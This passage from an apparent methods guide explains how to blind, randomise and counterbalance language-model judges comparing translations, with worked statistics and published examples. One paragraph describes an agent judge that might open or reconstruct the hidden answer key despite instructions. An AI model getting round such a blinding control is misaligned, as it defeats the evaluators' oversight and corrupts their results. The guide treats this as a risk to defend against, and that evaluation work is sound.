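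However, the prompt in the paper's appendix also gives the judge the drift score. The prompt includes a warning that being selected doesn't mean a translation is wrong, but a judge that reads "4.67" may still look harder for a fault. Some of the rise could therefore come from the score itself. Leaving the two lines with scores out of the prompt would have ruled this out. The author who checked 300 translations by hand did not know which model had produced them, but also saw the drift scores, so this check doesn't settle the question.

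The editor can measure such an influence in the same way as that of a stated origin, by swapping the information and leaving the texts in place. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) uses this method with short notes above the texts, such as one stating that a previous automated evaluator had selected the text.

A clean prompt isn't enough to keep the comparison blind if the judge is an agent with access to files. If the key is in the same folder as the translations, the agent may open it, perhaps only because it reads every file before starting. It could also rebuild the key from the program and its seed, or find the original file names in an old version of the folder. The editor should give the agent a separate folder containing only the prompt, and run it on an account that can't open the other folders. An instruction not to look at the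 key would work only if the agent obeyed it.

Finally, the judge can also use origins mentioned earlier in a conversation, so each comparison needs a new conversation, with any memory of past ones switched off. This is harder with people. For its human comparisons, *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a study of machine translation, used different source sentences in each experiment so that annotators couldn't guess the model from memory.

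### Misreading the answer

A judge may ignore the labels and write that "the first translation" is best. In the example, this should mean Model Y's version, which is in the first slot, but if the program lists the key alphabetically by label, the first row is K, Model Z. If the labels were numbers, the phrase itself would be ambiguous, since Translation 1 might be in the third slot. The safest rule is to accept only labels and to send the same prompt again if the answer contains anything else. Metzger and colleagues checked their judges' answers against a list of permitted values and retried invalid ones up to five times.

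The editor also has to decide in advance what to do with answers that stay unusable. Arize's program marks them "invalid" but scores them 0, the same as a tie, and it treats empty translations the same way. Averaging the scores then counts a technical failure as evidence that the texts are equally good. Lin and Lensenmayer tell their judge that an empty translation loses, and they leave out comparisons the judge refuses to make.

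Identical translations cause a different problem. Sproat and colleagues expected 500 translations, 100 sentences from each of five translators, but had only 497 different ones to assess. If Models X and Y both write "The letter arrived when no one was expecting it anymore", the judge has to rank one above the other arbitrarily. A program that finds the origin by searching for the winning text will also credit the same model every time, usually the first in its list. The editor can show the sentence once, enter both origins in the key and give both models the same result.

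The most deceptive error is to apply the shuffle in the wrong direction when decoding. If the origins have the numbers human 1, X 2, Y 3 and Z 4, the shuffled order is the list 3, 1, 4, 2. It gives the origin in each slot. A program may also keep the inverse list, 2, 4, 1, 3, which gives the slot of each origin. Both contain the numbers 1 to 4, so using the wrong one produces no error message:

| The judge picks | Correct origin | Origin from the inverse list |
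|---|---|---|
| slot 1 | Model Y | Model X |
| slot 2 | Human translator | Model Z |
| slot 3 | Model Z | Human translator |
| slot 4 | Model X | Model Y |

For this order all four results are wrong. For other orders some or all can be right, because a translation that stayed in place or traded places with another decodes correctly in either direction. With four translations, this applies to half of all verdicts on average. If the human translator won all 100 sentences, the faulty program would report about 50 wins for the human and 17 for each model, which is a believable result. With two translations the two lists are always the same, so a program that works on pairs can fail when someone adds a third translation.

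Looking up the label in a key like the one above avoids the inversion, but the editor should still test the program. She replaces Model Z's translations of 20 sentences with deliberately bad ones, such as "The letter never came, although everyone was expecting it", and runs the full procedure with a new shuffle for each sentence. The bad translation should come last every time. With the inverted list it would come last only about half the time, so a test on one sentence could easily miss the error, but the chance of it coming last in all 20 would be about one in a million.

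She should repeat the test with the bad translations in the human translator's place. A program that ignored the judge's ranking and always printed its starting list (human, X, Y, Z) would pass the first version, because Model Z is already last in that list. If either test fails, she can replace the judge with a few lines of code that always rank the bad sentence last. If the test still fails, the problem must be in the program rather than in the judge's knowledge of German.

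### How published evaluations handle the assignment

Evaluations with language models as judges differ a good deal in what they randomise and how much of it they report:

| Evaluation | Order | Seed | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Lensenmayer | one random side per pair | 42 | no |
| Arize | one side per pair, chosen by a hash | from the two texts | optional |
| Proverb study | random assignment to A and B | not stated | not reported |
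| Metzger and colleagues | one translation per prompt, so nothing to shuffle | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 solver | fixed | – | no |

None of the five describes a separate draw for the labels.

*JP-TL-Bench* compares a new model's translations of 70 texts with those of 20 fixed models, which makes 1,400 comparisons. If the labels are drawn fairly each time, the new model should be Translation A in about 700 of them, usually between 663 and 737. Even a judge that always chose A would therefore give it a win rate between about 47% and 53%, so an uneven draw hardly affects the overall score. However, the judge's bias still moves every model's win rate towards 50% and makes single verdicts unreliable. This may matter here because the default judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was one of the more biased models in tests by Norman and colleagues, though those tests used chat answers instead of translations.

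The paper says that the program draws the side once per pair with seed 42. This presumably means that it sets the seed once and then keeps drawing, since resetting the seed before each pair would always put the new model on the same side. The one-line description fits both readings, but readers can check the published code to see which is correct.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Proverbs Run in Pairs*, had GPT-4o mini compare translations of film dialogue containing proverbs. The model was given the surrounding lines and a reference translation, and answered A, B or tie. The researchers randomly assigned the two systems' translations to A and B, and write that this eliminated the influence of position. It does so only in the average result, and only if they repeated the random assignment for each line of dialogue, which the paper doesn't specify. Earlier in the same project, when they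 had a model score translations, they controlled for order more thoroughly by averaging two scores, one with the source text first and one with the translation first.

The last system in the table, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), solves a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. It puts up to 29 proposed solutions into one prompt, and three runs of the same judge each pick two. Land reports that the solutions appear in the same order in all three runs and calls this a weakness. Any advantage from an early or late position is therefore the same in each run, so agreement between the runs is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the puzzles have correct answers, a judge misled by position visibly lowers the system's score, whereas translations have no such score and the error would become part of the ranking unnoticed.

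### What to publish

To let others check the assignment, the editor should publish these records once the judging is over:

- the key for every item, with slot, label and origin
- the seed or the rule for computing it, any secret phrase, and the program with its version
- one complete prompt exactly as she sent it, and the template for the rest
- every answer as the judge wrote it, including invalid ones and retries
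- the rules for cleaning the texts, for ties and for identical translations

The key matters more than the seed because a reader can use it to count, without running any code, how often each origin had each slot and label. The checklist in *JP-TL-Bench* includes the versions of the judge and the prompt and, where possible, the comparison logs, but not the seed or which side each translation was on. The logs would be enough if they contained the full prompts. Land published the judges' transcripts, so others can measure the position bias he did not correct. *AutoDesign* (2026), a study of AI-made research posters, released a record of each anonymous comparison by its human reviewers.

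A complete prompt can reveal details that a summary omits. In describing their method, Metzger and colleagues mention the Pali text, the three human translations and the candidate. Only the prompt in the appendix shows that it also includes the drift score and names the human translators, always in the same order.

Even if the editor publishes the seed, she could have run the test with five seeds and kept the result she liked. A conventional seed such as 42 gives readers less reason to suspect this. Before she sends the first prompt, she can also add some random characters to the key file, so that nobody can work out its contents by guessing, and publish a hash of the file. Once she publishes the key file itself, anyone can compute its hash and check that she hasn't changed it.

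Copyright may prevent her from releasing the story or the human translation. Metzger and colleagues used three translators, one of whose licence doesn't allow adapted versions, and they left all three translators' work out of their public files. They released the passage numbers, the models' translations and the scripts so that researchers can assemble the rest from the original websites.

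## Judging in several orders and combining the verdicts

Lin and Lensenmayer judge each pair of translations only once, with the two translations in random order. Suppose the editor does the same with 100 sentences translated by Models X and Y, which are equally good, and her judge picks whichever translation comes first 65% of the time. X would win about 65 sentences if it always came first, but about 50 if she tossed a coin to set the order for each sentence.

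The tosses rarely come out exactly even, however. If X comes first in 55 of the 100 prompts, its expected share of wins is:

0.55 × 65% + 0.45 × 35% = 51.5%

A split at least this uneven, in favour of either model, happens in more than a third of such tests. The editor can remove the error by writing "X first" on 50 slips and "Y first" on another 50, shuffling them, and dealing one to each sentence. With this judge, the standard deviation of X's wins falls only from 5.0 to 4.8. With a judge that picks the first translation 90% of the time, it falls from 5.0 to 3.0.

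Neither method corrects an individual verdict. To find out whether a translation's wording or its position decided the verdict, the editor has to ask the model again with the translations in another order.

### Designs and what they cost

Counterbalancing a pair takes two prompts, one in each order. Comparing all four translations pair by pair this way takes 12 prompts per sentence, or 1,200 for 100 sentences.

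Listwise judging is cheaper. In a rotation, the first translation moves to the end of the list for each new prompt, so that four prompts put every translation in every slot once. A Williams design does this too, but it also balances which translation comes directly before which:

| Prompt | Rotation | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | human, X, Y, Z | human, X, Z, Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z, human | X, Y, human, Z |
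| 3 | Y, Z, human, X | Y, Z, X, human |
| 4 | Z, human, X, Y | Z, human, Y, X |

The rotation produces the same four orders as the ring described earlier, and Y comes after X in most of them. In the Williams design, each translation comes directly after each of the others exactly once.

A Williams design needs no more prompts than a rotation if the number of translations is even, but the standard version needs twice as many if the number is odd. For three items, that means all six possible orders, which *Ptolemy* (2026) used to compare three software interfaces. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) offered language models a list of ten schools of therapy in ten of the more than 3.6 million possible orders.

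| Translations | Rotation | Standard Williams design | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 120 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | 362,880 |

What comes before a text can affect the judge's verdict on it. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) put 30 research proposals into one prompt and had the judge accept or reject each in turn, then repeated this 200 times in new random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one.

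Li and Ding then simulated contests between six items, one of them slightly better than the rest. For a judge modelled on Claude Haiku, a Williams design found the best item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often than random shuffles did. With 18 prompts, the success rate was 51.2% instead of 48.1%. For a judge modelled on Gemini, the design made no detectable difference. The gain is modest but requires no extra prompts. It is uncertain whether the gain carries over to translations, because a judge that ranks four translations gives one answer for all of them rather than a series of decisions.

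The editor can also split the four Williams orders among her sentences. If she randomly assigns 25 sentences to each order, she needs only 100 prompts, and each origin appears in each slot exactly 25 times. She should still draw the letters separately for each prompt.

Repeating a comparison in the same order is no substitute for changing the order, because repeats average out only random variation. There was little of it in a test reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), where Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 80 pairs of chat answers ten times each from identical prompts and gave the same verdict all ten times for 92.5% of the pairs.

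### When the two orders disagree

Take the earlier judge that picked X's translation 80% of the time when it came first and 50% when it came second, and would have picked it 67% of the time (odds of 2 to 1) without the effect of order. If the two verdicts on a pair vary independently, 100 pairs of this kind should come out as follows:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X wins in both orders | 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 |
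| Y wins in both orders | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 |
| The first slot wins in both orders | 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 |
| The second slot wins in both orders | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 |

Half of the pairs have conflicting verdicts. If the editor calls each a tie and gives both models half a win, X scores 40 + 25 = 65%, slightly below the 67% of an unbiased judge. If she discards them, X has 40 wins out of 50, or 80%. Discarding them exaggerates X's lead even when the judge has no position bias, because it keeps only the pairs in which the same translation won twice, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1.

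With real texts the exaggeration is usually smaller, because some pairs have such a clear winner that the judge picks it whatever the order, but it can still be considerable. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the consistent pairs in their study of model families, the estimated family preference roughly tripled. They declined to treat this as a correction because the verdicts had determined which pairs stayed in.

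Averaging the two verdicts gives the same 65% as calling conflicts ties, as long as every verdict names a winner. The two rules can give different results when the judge can also say how much better a translation is. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of a chat benchmark, codes verdicts from −2 to 2 and averages them over both orders. If a judge calls X slightly better in one order (1) and the two equal in the other (0), the average is 0.5. One of the study's measures counts this as a win and another as a tie. The editor should therefore decide what average counts as a win before she sees the results.

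She can also keep conflicting pairs out of the ranking and report how many there were. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, used this rule for research ideas. Four models each proposed an experiment for 200 small groups of papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the resulting 1,200 pairs blind in both orders. In 950 pairs the same proposal won twice. The researchers call the other 250 order-sensitive:

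| Pair of models | Wins for the first-named | Wins for the second-named | Order-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 38 | 72 |
| GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 | 154 | 7 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 | 143 | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 166 | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180 | 4 | 16 |

The last column shows that the judge was least able to decide between models of similar strength, which a win rate alone would not show. GPT-5.2 beat Claude in 70% of the stable pairs, but its score falls to 63% if the order-sensitive pairs count as ties.

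Because the researchers kept these pairs, they could also test how much the ranking depended on them. Counting all 250 as ties left the ranking unchanged. Giving all of them to the lower-ranked model put Claude ahead of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek ahead of GLM-5, but the top two models stayed above the bottom two. The division between the upper and lower halves is therefore firm, while the order within each half is less certain.

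The paper's definition of "order-sensitive" includes every pair with at least one tie, even if the judge called the pair equal in both orders and order therefore made no difference. An editor who copies the method should list pairs that tied in both orders separately.

She should also check that her program swaps the texts. In the first batch of this benchmark, 65 prompts that were supposed to be reversed still had the proposals in the wrong places, and the researchers had to run them again.

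### Why two orders are not two observations

If the editor judges 100 sentences in both orders, she gets 200 verdicts on only 100 pairs of translations. If Model Y mistranslated a verb in one sentence, that mistake can make it lose both verdicts. Wang and colleagues count each pair once, because counting the orders separately would double the apparent sample size.

Suppose X wins 60% of the verdicts and the judge's choice never changes with the order. The second order then adds nothing, and the 95% confidence interval for X's win rate is about 50% to 70%. Treating all 200 verdicts as independent would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%, making X's lead look much more certain than it is.

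To avoid this, the editor can give each sentence one score for X (1, 0.5 or 0) and calculate the uncertainty from the 100 scores. If she compares all four translations in pairs, the six pairs for a sentence are also related, because they share the same four texts. When Wang and colleagues accounted for such sharing by resampling whole groups of papers instead of single pairs, their confidence intervals became 11% to 27% wider.

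### The Bradley–Terry model

Pairwise wins can be circular, so they don't always add up to a ranking. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each competitor a positive number, its strength. In the notation of *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), the probability that competitor i beats competitor j is:

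P(i beats j) = αᵢ ÷ (αᵢ + αⱼ)

If the human translator has a strength of 4, Model X of 2 and Model Y of 1, the human should beat X in 67% of comparisons, X should beat Y in 67%, and the human should beat Y in 80%. A program searches for the strengths that make the actual verdicts as probable as possible. If the wins are circular, the strengths come out close together. The model is simpler when each competitor's score is the logarithm of its strength, because the log-odds of a win then equal the difference between the two scores.

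The calculation fails if one translator wins every comparison, because no finite strength is high enough. Wang and colleagues decided in advance that they would then rely on ranks and ignore the exact strengths. The standard calculation also assumes independent comparisons, which is another reason not to enter the two orders as separate comparisons.

The basic model has no place for position bias. Two groups of researchers added one in September 2026, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*. In the version by Liu and colleagues, each judge has its own sensitivity, which measures how strongly it responds to differences in quality, and its own position effect:

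log-odds that the first text wins = sensitivity × (score of first − score of second) + position effect

OSCAR also has terms for length and for texts from the judge's own model family.

### What averaging over two orders loses

The editor still needs a position term even if she judges every pair in both orders and averages the verdicts. Liu and colleagues showed that averaging makes the judge fair but also makes it look less able to distinguish good translations from bad ones.

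Let p be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good translations. The judge's net preference for the first slot is D = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an unbiased judge and 1 for a judge that always picks the first. Either translation wins with probability p when shown first and 1 − p when shown second, so its average win rate over the two orders is exactly 50%.

Now suppose X is slightly better, which adds a small amount d to its log-odds in both orders. A small change in log-odds changes a probability by that amount times the probability times its complement. When X comes first, its chance of winning rises by p(1 − p)d. When it comes second, the chance rises by (1 − p)pd, which is the same. On average, therefore:

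chance that X wins ≈ ½ + p(1 − p)d

For an unbiased judge, p is ½ and p(1 − p) is ¼. Dividing one by the other gives the share of sensitivity that the biased judge keeps:

p(1 − p) ÷ ¼ = 4p(1 − p) = 1 − D²

A judge that picks the first translation 90% of the time has D = 0.8 and keeps 1 − 0.64 = 36%. X nearly always wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second, so a slight advantage in quality changes few verdicts.

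The formula applies to translations of nearly equal quality. The exact averages show what happens further apart:

| X's win rate with an unbiased judge | Average with a judge that picks the first of two equals 65% of the time | Average with a judge that picks it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 55% | 54.6% | 51.8% |
| 67% | 65.3% | 56.5% |
| 90% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 95.8% |

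The mildly biased judge loses almost no sensitivity. With the more biased judge, a clear preference of 2 to 1 looks like a narrow lead. A judge can also be too biased for swapping the order to be enough. Zhang and colleagues estimated that Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured one position by about 110 to 1 on news summaries, which would leave it with 3.6% of its sensitivity.

The editor has to make up for the loss with more sentences. If verdicts vary independently, she needs about 1 ÷ 0.36 = 2.8 times as many with the 90% judge as with an unbiased one to detect the same small difference. This assumes that each origin appears in each slot exactly equally often. If she leaves the slots to chance and ignores them in the analysis, she needs about 1 ÷ 0.36² = 7.7 times as many. Exact balance therefore helps most when the judge is strongly biased.

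Liu and colleagues tested their formula on published judgements of chat answers. They estimated 15 judges' position effects on one set of questions, then measured the judges' sensitivity on other questions with and without a position term. The ratio of the two sensitivities closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. For example, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity was 0.36 without the term and 0.67 with it.

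This matters most when the editor combines several judges, since some methods give less weight to judges with low sensitivity or drop them. In one dataset, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity without a position term and 15th with one. The term corrects the estimate but doesn't restore the information lost to the judge's bias, so a strongly biased judge still needs many more comparisons.

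On MT-Bench, the benchmark of chat responses, adding the term also moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place in the fitted scores for six models from 2023. A ranking from 1,689 human votes on the same answers matched the new order in all six places. This is encouraging, but it depends on two neighbours changing places, and the corrected scores predicted individual human votes only slightly better. Shrinkage alone also can't reorder two translations, because the better one keeps the higher average, but an uneven distribution of slots or the weights given to different judges can.

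Cai and colleagues also point out that averages don't quite fit the plain Bradley–Terry model. Suppose X beats Y by 2 to 1 on merit, and Y beats Z by 2 to 1. The 90% judge averages 56.5% for the better translation in both cases. From these figures the model predicts that X beats Z 62.7% of the time, but the judge's actual average is 64.0%. The mismatch is small here, and adding a position term to the model avoids it.

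They also prove that the position effect can sometimes be estimated when every pair appears in only one order. Suppose X always comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. When the log-odds of choosing the first slot are added across the three pairs, the differences in quality cancel, leaving three times the position effect. This estimate depends on the statistical model being right, whereas swapping a pair measures the effect directly.

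Changing the order can't do the same for a preference tied to the text itself. If the editor's judge favours smooth machine prose, it will do so in every slot. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that position bias can be estimated because the same pair appears in different orders, but that this method can't separate biases tied to the texts from quality.

Averaging verdicts can also favour one of two groups with the same average quality, and adding prompts makes this worse. Li and Ding simulated a yes-or-no judge and two groups of 15 items with the same average quality, one of which varied much more. The more varied group had the higher acceptance rate in 83.1% of simulations with 30 prompts and 98.1% with 150. A fitted model ranked each group higher about half the time, as it should. Whether the simple average is wrong depends on the question. Li and Ding define quality on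 the log-odds scale, but an editor who wants to know how many of a model's sentences are acceptable should look at the acceptance rate.

### Scoring each translation alone

Pointwise judging scores each translation separately, so neither comes first or second, and the scores also show how large the difference is. In pairwise comparisons, a judge may pick the same translation every time even though it would give the two almost identical scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls this mismatch the pairwise–pointwise gap.

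But a scoring prompt also contains a list if it describes what each mark means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats such a list as a multiple-choice question. It arranges the descriptions of the marks 1 to 5 in ten orders, five rotations forwards and five backwards, so that each mark appears in each position twice. A judge that went only by the text should then pick the mark in any given position 20% of the time. On the two datasets that had human marks, GPT-OSS-20B picked the mark in first position 26% and 28% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B picked the one in last position 29% and 31%.

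The order of the criteria also affects the marks. When a prompt asked for marks on several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average mark by as much as 0.8 points out of 5.

These effects threaten the editor's comparison less than slot bias does. All four translations are judged against the same list in the same order, so a judge that leans towards the first description marks them all too low or too high. The order of the list can still change the ranking of close translations. For 15% to 41% of the prompts in the study, the best of four texts was different when the researchers averaged over ten orders instead of using one. An average preference for one place in the list can't fully explain this, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost none and its top choice still changed for 21% to 38% of prompts. When marks are this close, almost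 any change to the prompt can reorder them.

Averaging over a few orders brings most of the benefit. Using ten orders improved agreement with human marks; three orders gave 70% of that improvement, and five gave 87%. Reading the same order ten times gave 8% of it. Random orders did about as well as perfectly balanced ones. Telling the judge to ignore the order had no effect, but adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

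Scoring four translations with three versions of the list takes 12 prompts per sentence, the same number as comparing all the pairs in both orders. A single fixed list takes four prompts and is enough to find clearly bad translations.

### How many orders are enough

One order per sentence is usually enough if the editor only wants to know which translator is better overall and can get more sentences. Suppose X and Y are about equally good, and the judge changes 30% of its verdicts when she swaps the order. If it judges 100 sentences, each in one random order, the standard error of X's win rate is 5.0 percentage points. Judging the same sentences in both orders lowers it to 4.2. If she uses the 100 extra prompts on new sentences instead, it falls to 3.5.

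Judging in the second order is the better use of her money only if more than half of the verdicts change. Random variation can't cause that many changes, because a judge that picks its favourite with probability q in either order gives two different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. A higher rate means that the translations' positions are affecting the judge's choices, and she should look for a better judge before she pays for more prompts.

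A pilot of 100 pairs, each judged in both orders, will show how often the verdict changes with the order. Sometimes order hardly matters. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates earlier political science research, fewer than 9% of pairwise verdicts changed with the order, and the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

A ranking can remain intact even when many verdicts change with the order, if the texts differ enough. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare 200 school texts for readability, with every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of pairs in the quarter that teachers had rated most alike, and for 96% in the quarter they had rated furthest apart. The small model Gemma-3-4B did so for only 22% of all pairs, and its conflicting verdicts almost always favoured the first text. Yet its ranking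 correlated at 0.68 with the teachers', compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which gave the same verdict in both orders for 78% of pairs.

Gemma's ranking was this good only because each text appeared equally often in each slot. The texts also ranged from easy to hard, whereas the editor's four translations are all competent, so comparisons between them will mostly resemble those in the closest quarter.

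More orders are worth running when she has to act on single verdicts, for example to choose which version of each sentence to print. The separate assessments of Sproat and colleagues and the combined criteria of Gao and colleagues made verdicts steadier, but many still changed with the order. She could judge each sentence in the four Williams orders, which takes 400 prompts in all, and accept a translation that comes first in at least three. The verdicts on the remaining sentences are too inconsistent to use, so a person who reads German should look at those.

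She should decide on this rule before she starts. If she rechecks only the sentences that her human translator lost, the recheck can only turn losses into wins, so the translator's score will rise even if the judge chooses at random.
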